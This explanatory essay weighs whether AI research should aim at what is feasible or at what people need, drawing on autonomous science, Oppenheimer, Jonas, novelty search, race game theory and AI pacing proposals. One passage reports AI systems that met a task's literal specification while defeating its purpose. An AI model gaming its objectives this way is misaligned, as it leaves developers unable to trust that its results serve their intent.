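# Should AI research aim at what can be built or at what ought to be built?

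## What the question asks and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories, and the companies, governments and foundations that fund them, have to decide which abilities to give AI systems next. Researchers, money and computing power are limited, so work on one ability leaves less for the rest. Some developers choose their targets from what is becoming technically possible. A prominent example is a system that does scientific research by itself. Others start from a problem that people have, such as a disease without a good treatment, and ask what would help. The answer may be technically modest. This disagreement is older than AI. Physicists had a version of it over the hydrogen bomb, and planners and philosophers took it up in the 1960s and 1970s.

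A capability goal is an ability that a research programme sets out to give AI systems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes one example, the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to develop AI systems that can make discoveries of Nobel Prize quality by 2050. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are much broader goals. AGI is a contested term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of them.

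A capability goal differs from an application, which is a use of an ability that already exists. Predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from the sequence of its building blocks was a capability goal for decades. AlphaFold 2, a system from the company DeepMind, greatly improved these predictions, and a public database now holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. A biologist who looks up one of these structures to study a parasite is applying the ability. Many arguments about AI concern only applications, and they come too late to affect which abilities exist.

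The pace of the work is also a separate question. Someone can favour a capability goal and still want pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. But goal and pace are sometimes hard to separate in practice. Differential technology development, which means speeding up protective or safer technologies relative to dangerous ones, is a policy about pace, but following it also requires ranking goals. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then do the same faster, is a capability goal that would change the pace of everything else.

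Researchers who study innovation use "technology-push" for starting from a tool and looking for problems it fits, and "demand-pull" for starting from a need and building what it requires. A programme's goal alone rarely shows which approach it follows. King, for instance, reaches one of the most ambitious goals in the field by arguing from need. He opens with climate change, food insecurity, drug-resistant infections, cancer and pandemics, argues that science must become much more productive to meet them, and concludes that AI is the only feasible way. A better test is what would make a programme change course. If a cheap vaccine dealt with the disease, a demand-pull programme would move on to another problem, while a technology-push programme would look for another disease to use its tool on.

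Needs also depend partly on technology. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner adopted Karl Marx's point that people's needs change with what they can produce. Once a society has organised itself around cars, for example, the need to get about becomes a need for a car. So researchers who start from needs still have to ask where those needs came from.

### Autonomous discovery, AI scientists and co-scientists

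In autonomous discovery, an AI system carries out a full cycle of research without meaningful human involvement. The system chooses the problem, forms hypotheses, tests them and reports the results. Adam, an early laboratory robot that studied the functions of genes in yeast, partly achieved this. It stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements. It chose experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart, carried them out with robotic equipment, interpreted the data and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King, who led the project, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own through such cycles. However, people had chosen yeast genetics for it, so Adam automated the cycle only from the hypothesis onwards.

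An AI scientist is a system intended to make discoveries autonomously. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes one called The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and several universities. It works on machine learning, where experiments run entirely on computers. Given a subfield, it proposes research ideas and discards those too close to published work. It then writes and runs the code for an experiment, plots the results, writes a paper and reviews it. In a 2025 test, the team gave it the theme of a conference workshop, picked the most promising outputs at each stage and submitted three manuscripts. One scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold.

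A co-scientist does part of the research while people keep at least one essential part, such as choosing the problem. Google's Co-Scientist is the best-known example. Its AI agents propose, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses, and human researchers decide what to pursue. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* (2026) reports that Filippo Menolascina, a bioengineer at the University of Edinburgh, has used it to search the literature for overlooked links and to generate hypotheses for his team. According to Google Research, experts guided the system in all three of its main laboratory tests, which covered new uses for existing drugs, new targets for treatment, and the mechanisms behind antimicrobial resistance.

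Authors draw the line between these categories in different places, and they differ mostly over who picks the problem. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) starts the autonomous workflow at hypothesis formation, and *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) leaves broad research directions to people even at its highest level of autonomy. King's definition requires only "a specified degree of autonomy". As of August 2026, *Quo Vadis?* (2026) still described the systems called AI scientists as working under human supervision.

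The choice of problem matters here because that is when a researcher can ask what people need. King says human scientists are still better than machines at several things, including recognising which questions are important rather than merely tractable. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) sorts systems into five levels of autonomy, and explains that the levels describe who holds control and responsibility, not how desirable the resulting science is. A system's higher level is evidence of what engineers can do, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should want a system with that much autonomy.

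### Two meanings of "risky"

Funders and critics can both call a project risky and mean different things. Funders who speak of "high-risk, high-reward" work nearly always mean research risk, the chance that the project fails, while critics usually mean harm risk, the chance that its success does damage.

A decision from October 1949 shows how much what can be built may differ from what ought to be built. The General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had to advise on a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The committee reported that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon, but recommended against it. The members had some doubts about cost. But Oppenheimer told a hearing on his security clearance in 1954 that they had advised against the bomb because they "did not like the weapon", not because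 they doubted it was feasible, according to the transcript Polenberg edited as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002). Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote in an annex that the weapon's unlimited destructiveness made its very existence a danger to humanity.

Reducing the research risk can also increase the risk of harm. If a project has probability *p* of succeeding, and success would cause an expected harm *h*, then the project's expected harm is *p* × *h*. Better engineering lowers the research risk by raising *p*, which also raises the expected harm unless something brings *h* down. A funder can spread research risk over many projects and accept that most will fail. Harm risk does not spread in the same way, because one success may be enough to do the damage, and the people harmed may have had no part in the decision.

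Discussions of AI priorities often set hard and risky goals against easy and beneficial ones. That is only one of the possible pairings. Difficulty and benefit vary separately, and each combination has examples among abilities that AI systems already have:

| | More beneficial | Less beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| **Harder** | Predicting protein structures | Beating the best human players at Go |
| **Easier** | Linking findings from separate medical literatures | Producing passable research papers in bulk |

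The placings are rough, and any of them could be disputed. Go is in the right-hand column because a better Go player helps few people directly, though methods from the work may prove useful elsewhere. The example of linking literatures goes back to 1986. That year the information scientist Don Swanson, using a method that needed nothing like an AI scientist, connected research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder, although no publication had linked the two.

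Risk of harm is a third scale, separate from difficulty and benefit, and it can be high in any of the four cells. Producing papers in bulk is comparatively easy, yet Lu and colleagues warn that it could overwhelm peer review and inflate research credentials. Autonomous discovery is hard and might be very beneficial, but it also carries a risk of harm. King, who is enthusiastic about it, lists the concentration of scientific power, the automation of error and a direct connection between machine reasoning and dangerous physical actions.

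### From "ought implies can" to "can implies ought"

The principle that "ought" implies "can", usually credited to Immanuel Kant, holds that a moral obligation presupposes the possibility of fulfilling it, as *The Freedom to Design Nature* puts it in a discussion of Kant. For example, nobody has a duty to rescue a swimmer whom nobody can reach. The principle limits duties without creating any, so it does not support the reverse inference at issue here, from what people can do to what they ought to do.

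Hasan Ozbekhan, a planner at the System Development Corporation in California, reversed the maxim that "ought" implies "can" in the title of his 1967 paper, *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*. He was describing, not recommending, technological civilisation's habit of treating a project's feasibility as a reason, even a sufficient reason, to carry it out. This is the usual meaning of the phrase "technological imperative": if something can be built, it will be or ought to be. Ozbekhan proposed that planners first establish norms, meaning what they want a society to be like, and then assess feasibility in the light of those norms. Policy would then escape what he called the prison of "expediency" and become a matter of "relevance". This is close to what is now called demand-pull, though norms cover more than needs.

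Oppenheimer gave the best-known statement of the habit in the same 1954 testimony. By early 1951 physicists had new ideas for the hydrogen bomb that made it look far more workable, and the committee's moral objections disappeared from its later reports. Oppenheimer explained the change by saying that when people see something "technically sweet", they "go ahead and do it". People argue about what to do with it, he said, only after the technical success, as they had with the atomic bomb. He could have been describing how scientists behave or defending it. He also gave a different reason for going ahead, which is quoted less often. With the later technical knowledge, he said, the committee would have seen that keeping the weapon from the Soviet Union was almost hopeless. An elegant design is no reason to want a weapon, but it may be some evidence that an opponent will find the design too, and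 in that indirect way feasibility can properly affect the decision.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, used both reasons to explain his own career. When people asked why he worked on a potentially dangerous technology, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark. He had stopped doing so by the time he left Google in 2023, according to McNicoll's *Geoffrey Hinton*, which cites an interview in the New York Times. Instead, he told the newspaper, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Hinton called this "the normal excuse", which suggests that he did not think it a full justification.

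The philosopher Hans Jonas thought the problem went deeper than scientists' motives. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), he argued that earlier ethics could rest on the assumption that human action had a short reach. An act mostly affected people who were alive and nearby, its results appeared soon, and ordinary good sense was enough to judge it. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, accumulate and may be irreversible, and people's ability to predict them lags behind their ability to produce them. In his view, technology had changed from a limited means to definite ends into an open-ended advance that people pursue for its own sake, so that man is now "the doer of what he can do".

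From this Jonas drew a new imperative, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the lasting survival of genuine human life. He addressed it to public policy more than to individuals, since no single inventor controls the total effect. He also conceded that logic alone does not support it, because one can sacrifice the future to the present without contradicting oneself. The duty to ensure that humanity continues needs some other foundation. Jonas therefore offers someone choosing a capability goal a limit and a call for humility about prediction, but little help in choosing among goals within that limit.

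Winner used the phrase "technological imperative" in a narrower sense than the common one. He meant that a technology works only if its surroundings change to suit it. Cars, for example, need factories, repair shops, fuel and roads. The imperative is conditional. People who want a result and choose a technology to achieve it must also supply everything that technology requires, but nothing obliges them to make that first choice. The first choice matters more, however, because it creates pressure to make later ones, and societies can end up paying for things they never chose. An AI scientist of the kind King describes would need robotic laboratories, experimental protocols that machines can read and formal records of scientific knowledge. Once a research system had paid for all this, the people in it would have strong reasons to keep using it, whatever they had thought of the goal at the start.

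### The missing premise

None of these writers supplies a valid step from "X can be built" to "X ought to be built", because Kant's principle doesn't work in reverse. The principle is that if someone ought to do X, they can do X. It implies that no one is obliged to do what they can't do, but it doesn't imply that people ought to do whatever they can, just as "all doctors have degrees" doesn't imply that everyone with a degree is a doctor. The reversed rule would also create conflicting duties. A laboratory that can build X can normally also leave X unbuilt, so it would have a duty to build X and a duty not to, and whatever it did would be wrong.

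An argument from need has a similar gap. The fact that people need a treatment for a disease does not imply that AI researchers ought to work on it, unless a missing AI ability is part of the reason those people lack the treatment. The obstacle may instead be money or a shortage of clinics.

Those who want to go from "can" to "ought" must therefore add a premise. One common premise is that X would do great good. Its defender has to show that the expected benefit exceeds both the expected harm and what the same people and money would achieve on the best alternative. Another is that someone will build X anyway. Its defender has to show that rivals would build it at about the same time, and that the world goes better if the more careful party gets there first. If the outcome is merely no worse, the premise can excuse building X but can't establish a duty to build it. Other premises count against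 building X, such as the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's view that it is wrong to hand some things to computers even when computers can do them.

The remaining premise is that nobody can foresee the uses of X, so researchers should build it and find out. History supports the claim about foresight. Winner points out that Blaise Pascal, Gottfried Leibniz and Charles Babbage had no idea what would become of their calculating machines. But ignorance of the uses is as much a reason for caution as for confidence, and the premise justifies building X only if unforeseen uses turn out good on balance. Its defenders usually appeal to the record of past technologies. A report for the US National Academy of Sciences, which Winner quotes with some impatience, held that the benefits of advancing technology "vastly outweigh" all the injuries. Even if that is right about the past as a whole, it is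 an average over many technologies, most of which could do only limited damage when they went wrong. Jonas denied that such a record could settle the matter, because when effects accumulate and change the conditions for everything that comes after, each new step is without precedent.

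## The case for aiming at the hardest capabilities

Supporters of autonomous discovery give three independent reasons why it ought to be built if it can be. Some argue that it would bring cures forward by decades, so every year without it means avoidable deaths. Others argue that a machine able to do science in general would meet many needs at once. And some researchers hold that valuable results often come by routes nobody could have planned, which favours exploring widely over working on a chosen problem.

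### Decades of medicine in a few years

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known version of the medical argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that "powerful AI" would compress the progress human biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It could run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body, but it could direct people or laboratory robots.

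Many biologists doubt that AI can do so much, because they think it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that he means "a virtual biologist" rather than a tool for data analysis. It would design and run experiments, invent new methods and tell people what to try next, as the head of a laboratory does with graduate students. He thinks the large gain comes from speeding up the whole research process. His essay therefore supports aiming at the hard capability in particular, since better tools for single steps would leave the other steps slow.

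The estimate rests on Amodei's view that about one major discovery a year, often a technique such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The successful projects were often small, so money was probably not the main constraint. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so copies of an AI system could pursue them in parallel.

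Amodei expects less than a hundredfold speedup, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He is less worried about clinical trials, which he argues are slow largely because most new drugs barely work and only a very large trial can detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines, which worked well, in nine months.

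These reasons make a speed-up plausible, but they only weakly support a figure as definite as tenfold, which Amodei himself calls a guess. Successful scientists attract better students and more money, so their repeated success reflects more than skill. The delay over CRISPR also looks more avoidable in hindsight than it would have in the 1980s, when CRISPR was one of many bacterial oddities.

### What a year of delay costs

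If Amodei is roughly right, delay has a price in lives. He doesn't calculate it, but an example shows how to. Take a disease that kills 500,000 people a year, which is roughly the worldwide toll of pancreatic cancer, and assume that:

- a good treatment would prevent half of those deaths;
- ordinary research would find the treatment in 40 years, and a successful programme to build AI scientists would lead to it in 10, which is 30 years sooner;
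- the programme has a 20% chance of success, and if it fails the treatment arrives at the ordinary date.

The programme then prevents an expected 500,000 × 0.5 × 30 × 0.2 = 1.5 million deaths. Delaying the whole programme by a year loses one year of that benefit, or 500,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 50,000 lives. The second calculation doesn't include the 30 years, so a year's delay loses the same number of lives whether AI saves three decades or one, as long as the AI programme still beats ordinary research.

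| Change to the assumptions | Deaths the programme prevents | Deaths from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500,000 | 50,000 |
| Treatment comes 10 years sooner, not 30 | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Treatment prevents a quarter of deaths, not half | 750,000 | 25,000 |
| Chance of success is 2%, not 20% | 150,000 | 5,000 |

The assumptions are multiplied together, so the result depends most on the least certain one, the chance of success. Health agencies count deaths fairly well, and a treatment worth waiting for must prevent a good share of them. But there have been too few similar programmes to estimate the chance of success from, and sensible people could put it at 2% or at 50%.

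The 20% also has to represent the difference this programme makes. If other laboratories would build the same system by the same date, the programme saves nobody, however good the treatment is. Amodei writes that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable because market forces drive them, and he gives this as a reason for talking mostly about risks, where people's actions can change more. Someone who agrees with him has good reason to look forward to AI scientists, but much less reason to put extra money into them.

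The most serious objection is that the calculation leaves out harm. Suppose success also brings some chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive. A year's delay that lowers this chance by more than about one in 160,000 then saves more lives, in expectation, than the 50,000 lost to the delay. A defender can reply that AI scientists would work on many diseases at once, which raises the threshold. For a hundred diseases of this size, which together would account for most deaths in the world, it is still only about one in 1,600. Fuller models of this trade-off also have to count longer lives and future generations.

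Defenders reply first that waiting lowers the risk only if people use the time well. If safety researchers learn nothing during a year's delay, just as many lives are lost and AI is no safer. Their second reply is to keep the goal and work on the harm directly, as Amodei does. He presented *Machines of Loving Grace* as a picture of what happens "if everything goes right", and in January 2026 he published a long companion essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the essay judged the world "considerably closer to real danger" than it had been in 2023. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay more worth reading for its remedies than for its warnings. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that every new technology presents "a dilemma between innovation and safety", and Anthropic published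 a legislative proposal on testing the most advanced models.

This second reply is reasonable, but it means the lives saved count in favour of the goal only if testing and other safeguards reduce the risk enough. We can't determine from the delay calculation whether they do.

### One ability for many needs

The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano made the argument from generality, which doesn't depend on a forecast about any particular disease, when he proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) divides the challenge into two parts. Engineers must build a system that makes many discoveries with a high degree of autonomy. The system must also choose its own research topics strategically and be able to explain the value of its findings to people. The prize is a symbol, and Kitano would consider the challenge practically met once the Nobel committee had to worry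 about whether a candidate was human.

Kitano calls human science "value-driven" because researchers pick questions that seem likely to have important answers. He wants AI scientists to be "exploration-driven" instead, generating and testing as many hypotheses as they can, regardless of how important each seems, in the expectation that some will turn out to matter. He argues that this approach includes ordinary problem-solving, since the answers to particular problems are among all the hypotheses. A single investment could then help both a cancer researcher and a plant breeder.

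He has another reason, which he calls the horizon problem, for testing hypotheses that look unimportant. Suppose a great discovery depends on several dull ones. A researcher who always takes the most promising next step will never make the dull discoveries, and so will never reach the great one.

Kitano expects critics to say that asking the right question matters more in science than brute force. He replies with the history of chess and Go. Early AI researchers widely believed that brute force would fail at chess and that programs would need human-like rules of thumb, but programs using massive computation and machine learning later beat the best players at both games. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying any human games, surpassed an earlier version that had studied them. Kitano concedes that science is harder because its hypotheses may be infinite in number, its records are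 often inaccurate, and its experiments take time and money. He therefore proposes starting only with hypotheses about the molecular mechanisms behind biological processes. He also cites an analysis of more than 1,600 papers which found that commercial robots could already automate 86–89% of the experimental protocols in them.

### From Adam and Eve to a general scientist

The early evidence for such a machine comes from Adam, the yeast-genetics robot, and its successor Eve, which worked on early-stage drug discovery. Eve tested chemical compounds, learned from the results which others looked promising, and tested those next. According to Kitano, Eve searched existing drugs for treatments for neglected diseases and picked out a cancer compound as a possible malaria drug. King sees Adam as the ancestor of AI scientists and Eve as that of "self-driving laboratories", in which each round of results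 determines the next round of experiments.

King says that the same general philosophy guided both robots, Adam and Eve, so the approach carried over from one field to another, but moving from yeast to drugs took a new robot. Eve could work only towards fixed targets, with tests that people had set up beforehand. Kitano calls both robots "highly automated, but not autonomous" because people had designed the problem and the process in detail. The two robots therefore show that engineers can automate the research cycle in more than one field, but not that they can build a single machine that works in any field.

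King next plans to combine Adam's reasoning about hypotheses with Eve's efficient searching. He thinks engineers have automated the individual parts of science and that the remaining problem is to integrate them. On his scale of autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5, a level 3 system runs its own experiments on a question people have set. At level 4 it pursues a whole research programme within a broad field, and at level 5 it also identifies important problems and invents new concepts and methods. To reach that level, a system would have to change the way it represents a problem, recognise when an instrument isn't good enough, and distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment.

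King also gives reasons to expect AI to do well at science in particular. A scientific problem usually requires knowledge of a limited context, whereas many everyday problems draw on knowledge of almost anything. An experimenter also has no opponent trying to mislead them, unlike people in business or war, who often do.

Critics can accept all this and still object that generality only postpones the choice of purpose. Someone must still direct a machine that could serve any need to a particular one, and those who can pay are likely to direct it first. Kitano's challenge would eventually leave the choice of topic to the machine, but nobody yet knows what standard to give it. Krenn and Champion (2026) support autonomous science but acknowledge this difficulty in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*. In the SciMuse project, more than a hundred research group leaders of Germany's Max Planck Society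 rated over 4,000 AI-generated research ideas. Krenn and Champion report that they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. Even if they could, an idea that interests research leaders may not help anyone else.

The natural reply is that a later choice can be better informed, and that people will still be there to make it. *Quo Vadis?* describes research in which the scientist's role shrinks largely to defining the objective, prompting the AI system and supervising it. Even at King's level 4, people set the main goals, the resources and the ethical limits. On this view, autonomous systems take over the labour of research, and people mainly decide what the research is for.

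That answers the charge that purpose disappears, but it doesn't show that anyone can postpone choosing one. Kitano admits that AI scientists will have limited resources, so someone must decide which hypotheses they test first. His own starting point, molecular mechanisms, favours medicine and would do little for flood defences. The robots that laboratories bought for this work would influence later projects, as Winner's argument implies, so a programme that claims to be neutral among needs will favour some of them when it orders its equipment.

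### Routes that nobody can plan

Kitano's horizon problem has an experimental counterpart. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that an ambitious objective is often a poor guide, because the steps that lead to it may not resemble it. Someone with two fingers stuck in a woven finger trap, for example, has to push them further in to get free. A search that rewards only visible progress will reject that step. Stanley and Lehman call such problems deceptive, and they designed a method called novelty search to deal with them. When the task is to get a simulated robot through a maze, the method works like this:

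1. Start with a population of small neural networks, each of which can steer the robot.
2. Let each network steer for a fixed time, and record where the robot ends up.
3. Score each network by how far its end point lies from the nearest end points of other networks, both in the present population and in an archive of earlier ones.
4. Add the network to the archive if its score is high enough.
5. Breed the next generation from the highest scorers, with random changes that sometimes make the networks more complex.
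6. Repeat, and check whether a robot has reached the exit only in order to know when to stop.

The novelty score of a network *x* is the average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours, ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μ*ᵢ*), where μ*ᵢ* is the *i*th nearest. The formula contains no information about the exit. Novelty search still makes progress because the easy ways to be different soon run out. Once robots have run into all the nearby walls, a robot can end up somewhere new only if its network has learned to steer around them.

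*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compared this method with two others that differed only in how they chose which networks to breed. One rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, and the other picked networks at random. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to walls and four that showed the direction of the exit. Both mazes had dead ends close to the exit, and in the hard maze a robot had to move well away from the exit before reaching it. Each run allowed up to 250,000 trials.

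| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness to the exit | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

In the hard maze, rewarding apparent progress worked no better than chance. In the medium maze it always worked, but took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. Lehman and Stanley found a similar gap when they evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Novelty search produced walkers that covered an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, while rewarding distance produced walkers that averaged 2.9 metres.

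Stanley and Lehman drew a much wider conclusion from such results. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* compares the method with the growth of technology, mathematics and art, none of which has a single fixed goal. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they give the example of rock and roll, which grew out of jazz and blues even though the musicians who played those styles early in the twentieth century weren't trying to invent it. For research, this suggests following whatever is new and interesting and expecting useful results to turn up along the way. It is the most principled defence of technology-push because it doesn't require anyone to predict the benefits.

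### From mazes to research policy

The experiment with the missing walls is a good reason to doubt that a result about simulated robots carries over to research policy. Robots that could leave the maze kept finding new places to stop in the open ground outside, and learned nothing about the maze. Kitano describes the space of scientific hypotheses as open-ended and possibly infinite, which makes it more like the open maze than the closed one. A simulated trial also takes very little time or money, while a single clinical trial can take years. The reward for closeness to the exit was crude because it ignored the walls, whereas scientists looking for a cure can measure progress in several ways and change their measure when they get stuck. Other researchers have solved deceptive problems without giving up objectives, by splitting the objective into parts.

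Stanley and Lehman's defenders can point out that aiming at the exit failed in the open maze too, and that the history of science contains real cases of the pattern. Kitano describes an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory who mistakenly used far too much of a chemical and produced a thin film. Work on that film led to plastics that conduct electricity. But Kitano also describes Shinya Yamanaka, who achieved the well-defined goal of reprogramming cells through a systematic search. A few famous cases can't show how often each approach succeeds, especially because explorations that led nowhere rarely become famous.

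Lehman and Stanley warned readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better" than search with an objective. They suggested using novelty to find a rough solution and an objective to refine it. A replication by Mouret, which they cite, supports that advice. Novelty search alone solved the maze fastest, but combining novelty with the objective produced more exact solutions.

Even if the lesson carries over, it is an odd reason to make autonomous discovery a central goal. A machine that does Nobel-quality science by 2050 is the kind of distant objective that Stanley and Lehman distrust, and the inventions that make it possible may look nothing like an AI scientist. Their argument better supports varied, exploratory AI research. It also gives no reason to avoid aiming directly at modest needs, since aiming at the exit solved the medium maze every time. It applies to very hard needs, such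 as preventing Alzheimer's disease, where nobody knows what the intermediate steps look like.

Exploration also carries a risk of harm that is absent in a simulated maze. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which Lehman co-authored, collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. Some surprises were welcome, such as Move 37, which broke the conventions of expert play and helped AlphaGo win a Go match in 2016. In others, a system did what its task literally specified but defeated the task's purpose. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both kinds of surprise, and they call for well-scoped objectives, rigorous checking and human judgment when AI does science.

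Lehman and Stanley suggested in 2011 that a search for novelty could include minimal criteria, basic requirements that every candidate must meet before it can reproduce. These would keep the search manageable in domains with no natural boundaries. In research, people could use such criteria to rule out dangerous directions while still exploring widely, without having to say in advance where the remaining directions should lead.

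## The argument that someone will build it anyway

Arguments for the hardest capabilities rest on comparing a world in which a programme goes ahead with one in which it doesn't. Many developers think this comparison is pointless because someone else would build the same thing if they held back. That belief can rest on any of three claims, which people often fail to distinguish.

The inevitability claim is that "technology happens because it is possible." Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said this in a 2023 New York Times profile by Cade Metz, borrowing the idea from Oppenheimer. The replacement claim is that if one developer abstains, its rivals will continue and the outcome will be the same. The careful-leader claim is that some developer will be in front, so it had better be one that takes the dangers seriously.

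The claims behind this argument support each other less than they seem to. A technology might be inevitable in the long run and still arrive five years later because a leading laboratory held back, and safety researchers might badly need those five years. The claim that someone else would replace a developer who held back also conflicts with the claim that a careful developer should lead. If it matters who leads, one developer's choices affect the outcome, and they can make it worse, for instance by making rivals hurry.

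### A race that neither side wants

Game theory shows how rivals can end up racing against their own wishes. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between racing and restraint, meaning a pace that safety work can match. In arbitrary units, assume that:

- each gains 6 if they move at the same speed, but if only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains 2;
- the chance of a catastrophe is zero if both restrain, 15% if one races and 20% if both do;
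- a catastrophe costs each developer 20, whoever caused it.

If A races alone, its expected payoff is 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 7, while B gets 2 − 0.15 × 20 = −1. If both race, each gets 6 − 0.20 × 20 = 2. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | −1, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, −1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 7 by racing and 6 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and −1 by restraining. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same goes for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had restrained.

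The replacement claim is only partly true even here. If A drops out, B still races, but the chance of a catastrophe falls from 20% to 15%. Everyone shares that benefit but only A gives something up for it, so A has no selfish reason to drop out.

### When restraint becomes stable

A worse catastrophe changes the game. The next table keeps every other assumption and shows A's payoffs as the shared loss grows.

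| Loss to each | Both restrain | Only A races | Only B races | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 7 | −1 | 2 | Both race |
| 40 | 6 | 4 | −4 | −2 | Both restrain, or both race |
| 100 | 6 | −5 | −13 | −14 | Both restrain |

At a loss of 40, each developer wants to do whatever the other does, so both keep holding back if they trust each other and keep racing if they don't. The same is true of any loss between about 27 and 80. Above 80, restraint is the better choice even against a rival who races, because racing too would add more danger than benefit. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (Time, 2023) that AI may be like this. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far bank, where one person sprinting because a neighbour might sprint could drown everyone.

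But the risk of a shared catastrophe deters only developers who think it is high enough. A developer who thinks the true risks are a fifth of these figures will treat a loss of 100 as if it were 20, and race. A more worried rival can hold back and still be harmed by the resulting disaster.

An agreement can make restraint stable even at a loss of 20, provided each side can see what the other is doing. Suppose both promise restraint, and B will start racing as soon as it notices A cheating. If B notices when a fraction *q* of the contest is over, A gets roughly 7*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 5*q*. A gets 6 by keeping the promise, so it gains by cheating only if *q* is above 0.8. The agreement therefore needs no separate punishment for cheating, as long as B finds out in time to catch up.

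If AI systems are speeding up AI research, a short head start may decide the contest, so monitoring could fail by being too slow. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and then move computing power from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. They estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway phase of recursive self-improvement, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

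### Restraint in biology

Biologists have tried restraint several times. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for experiments that looked more dangerous and kept a few off limits. Berg recalled in Nature in 2008 that laboratories had universally observed the pause.

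Conditions made restraint easier. Few laboratories could do the work, and many relied on the US National Institutes of Health, which made following the rules a condition of its grants in 1976. The pause lasted about seven months, so scientists lost some time but did not have to abandon any important line of research. They could also continue more safely by using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. As evidence of safety built up, regulators relaxed the rules. Berg did not think the method would work everywhere, and warned that it is too late once corporate scientists dominate a field. Companies have dominated frontier AI for years.

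Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Three years later the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. CRISPR, the editing tool he used, was by then cheap and familiar enough for one determined team to break the norm.

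What happened next supports the case for restraint. Scientists condemned the experiment, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and by the end of 2025 no other team had announced such a birth. Françoise Baylis and colleagues, who surveyed national policies in 2020, found that 75 countries prohibited the practice and none expressly permitted it. Most families lose little from the prohibition, since couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead. Commercial interest may still weaken the prohibition. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a US start-up, Preventive, had raised $30 million to research embryo editing.

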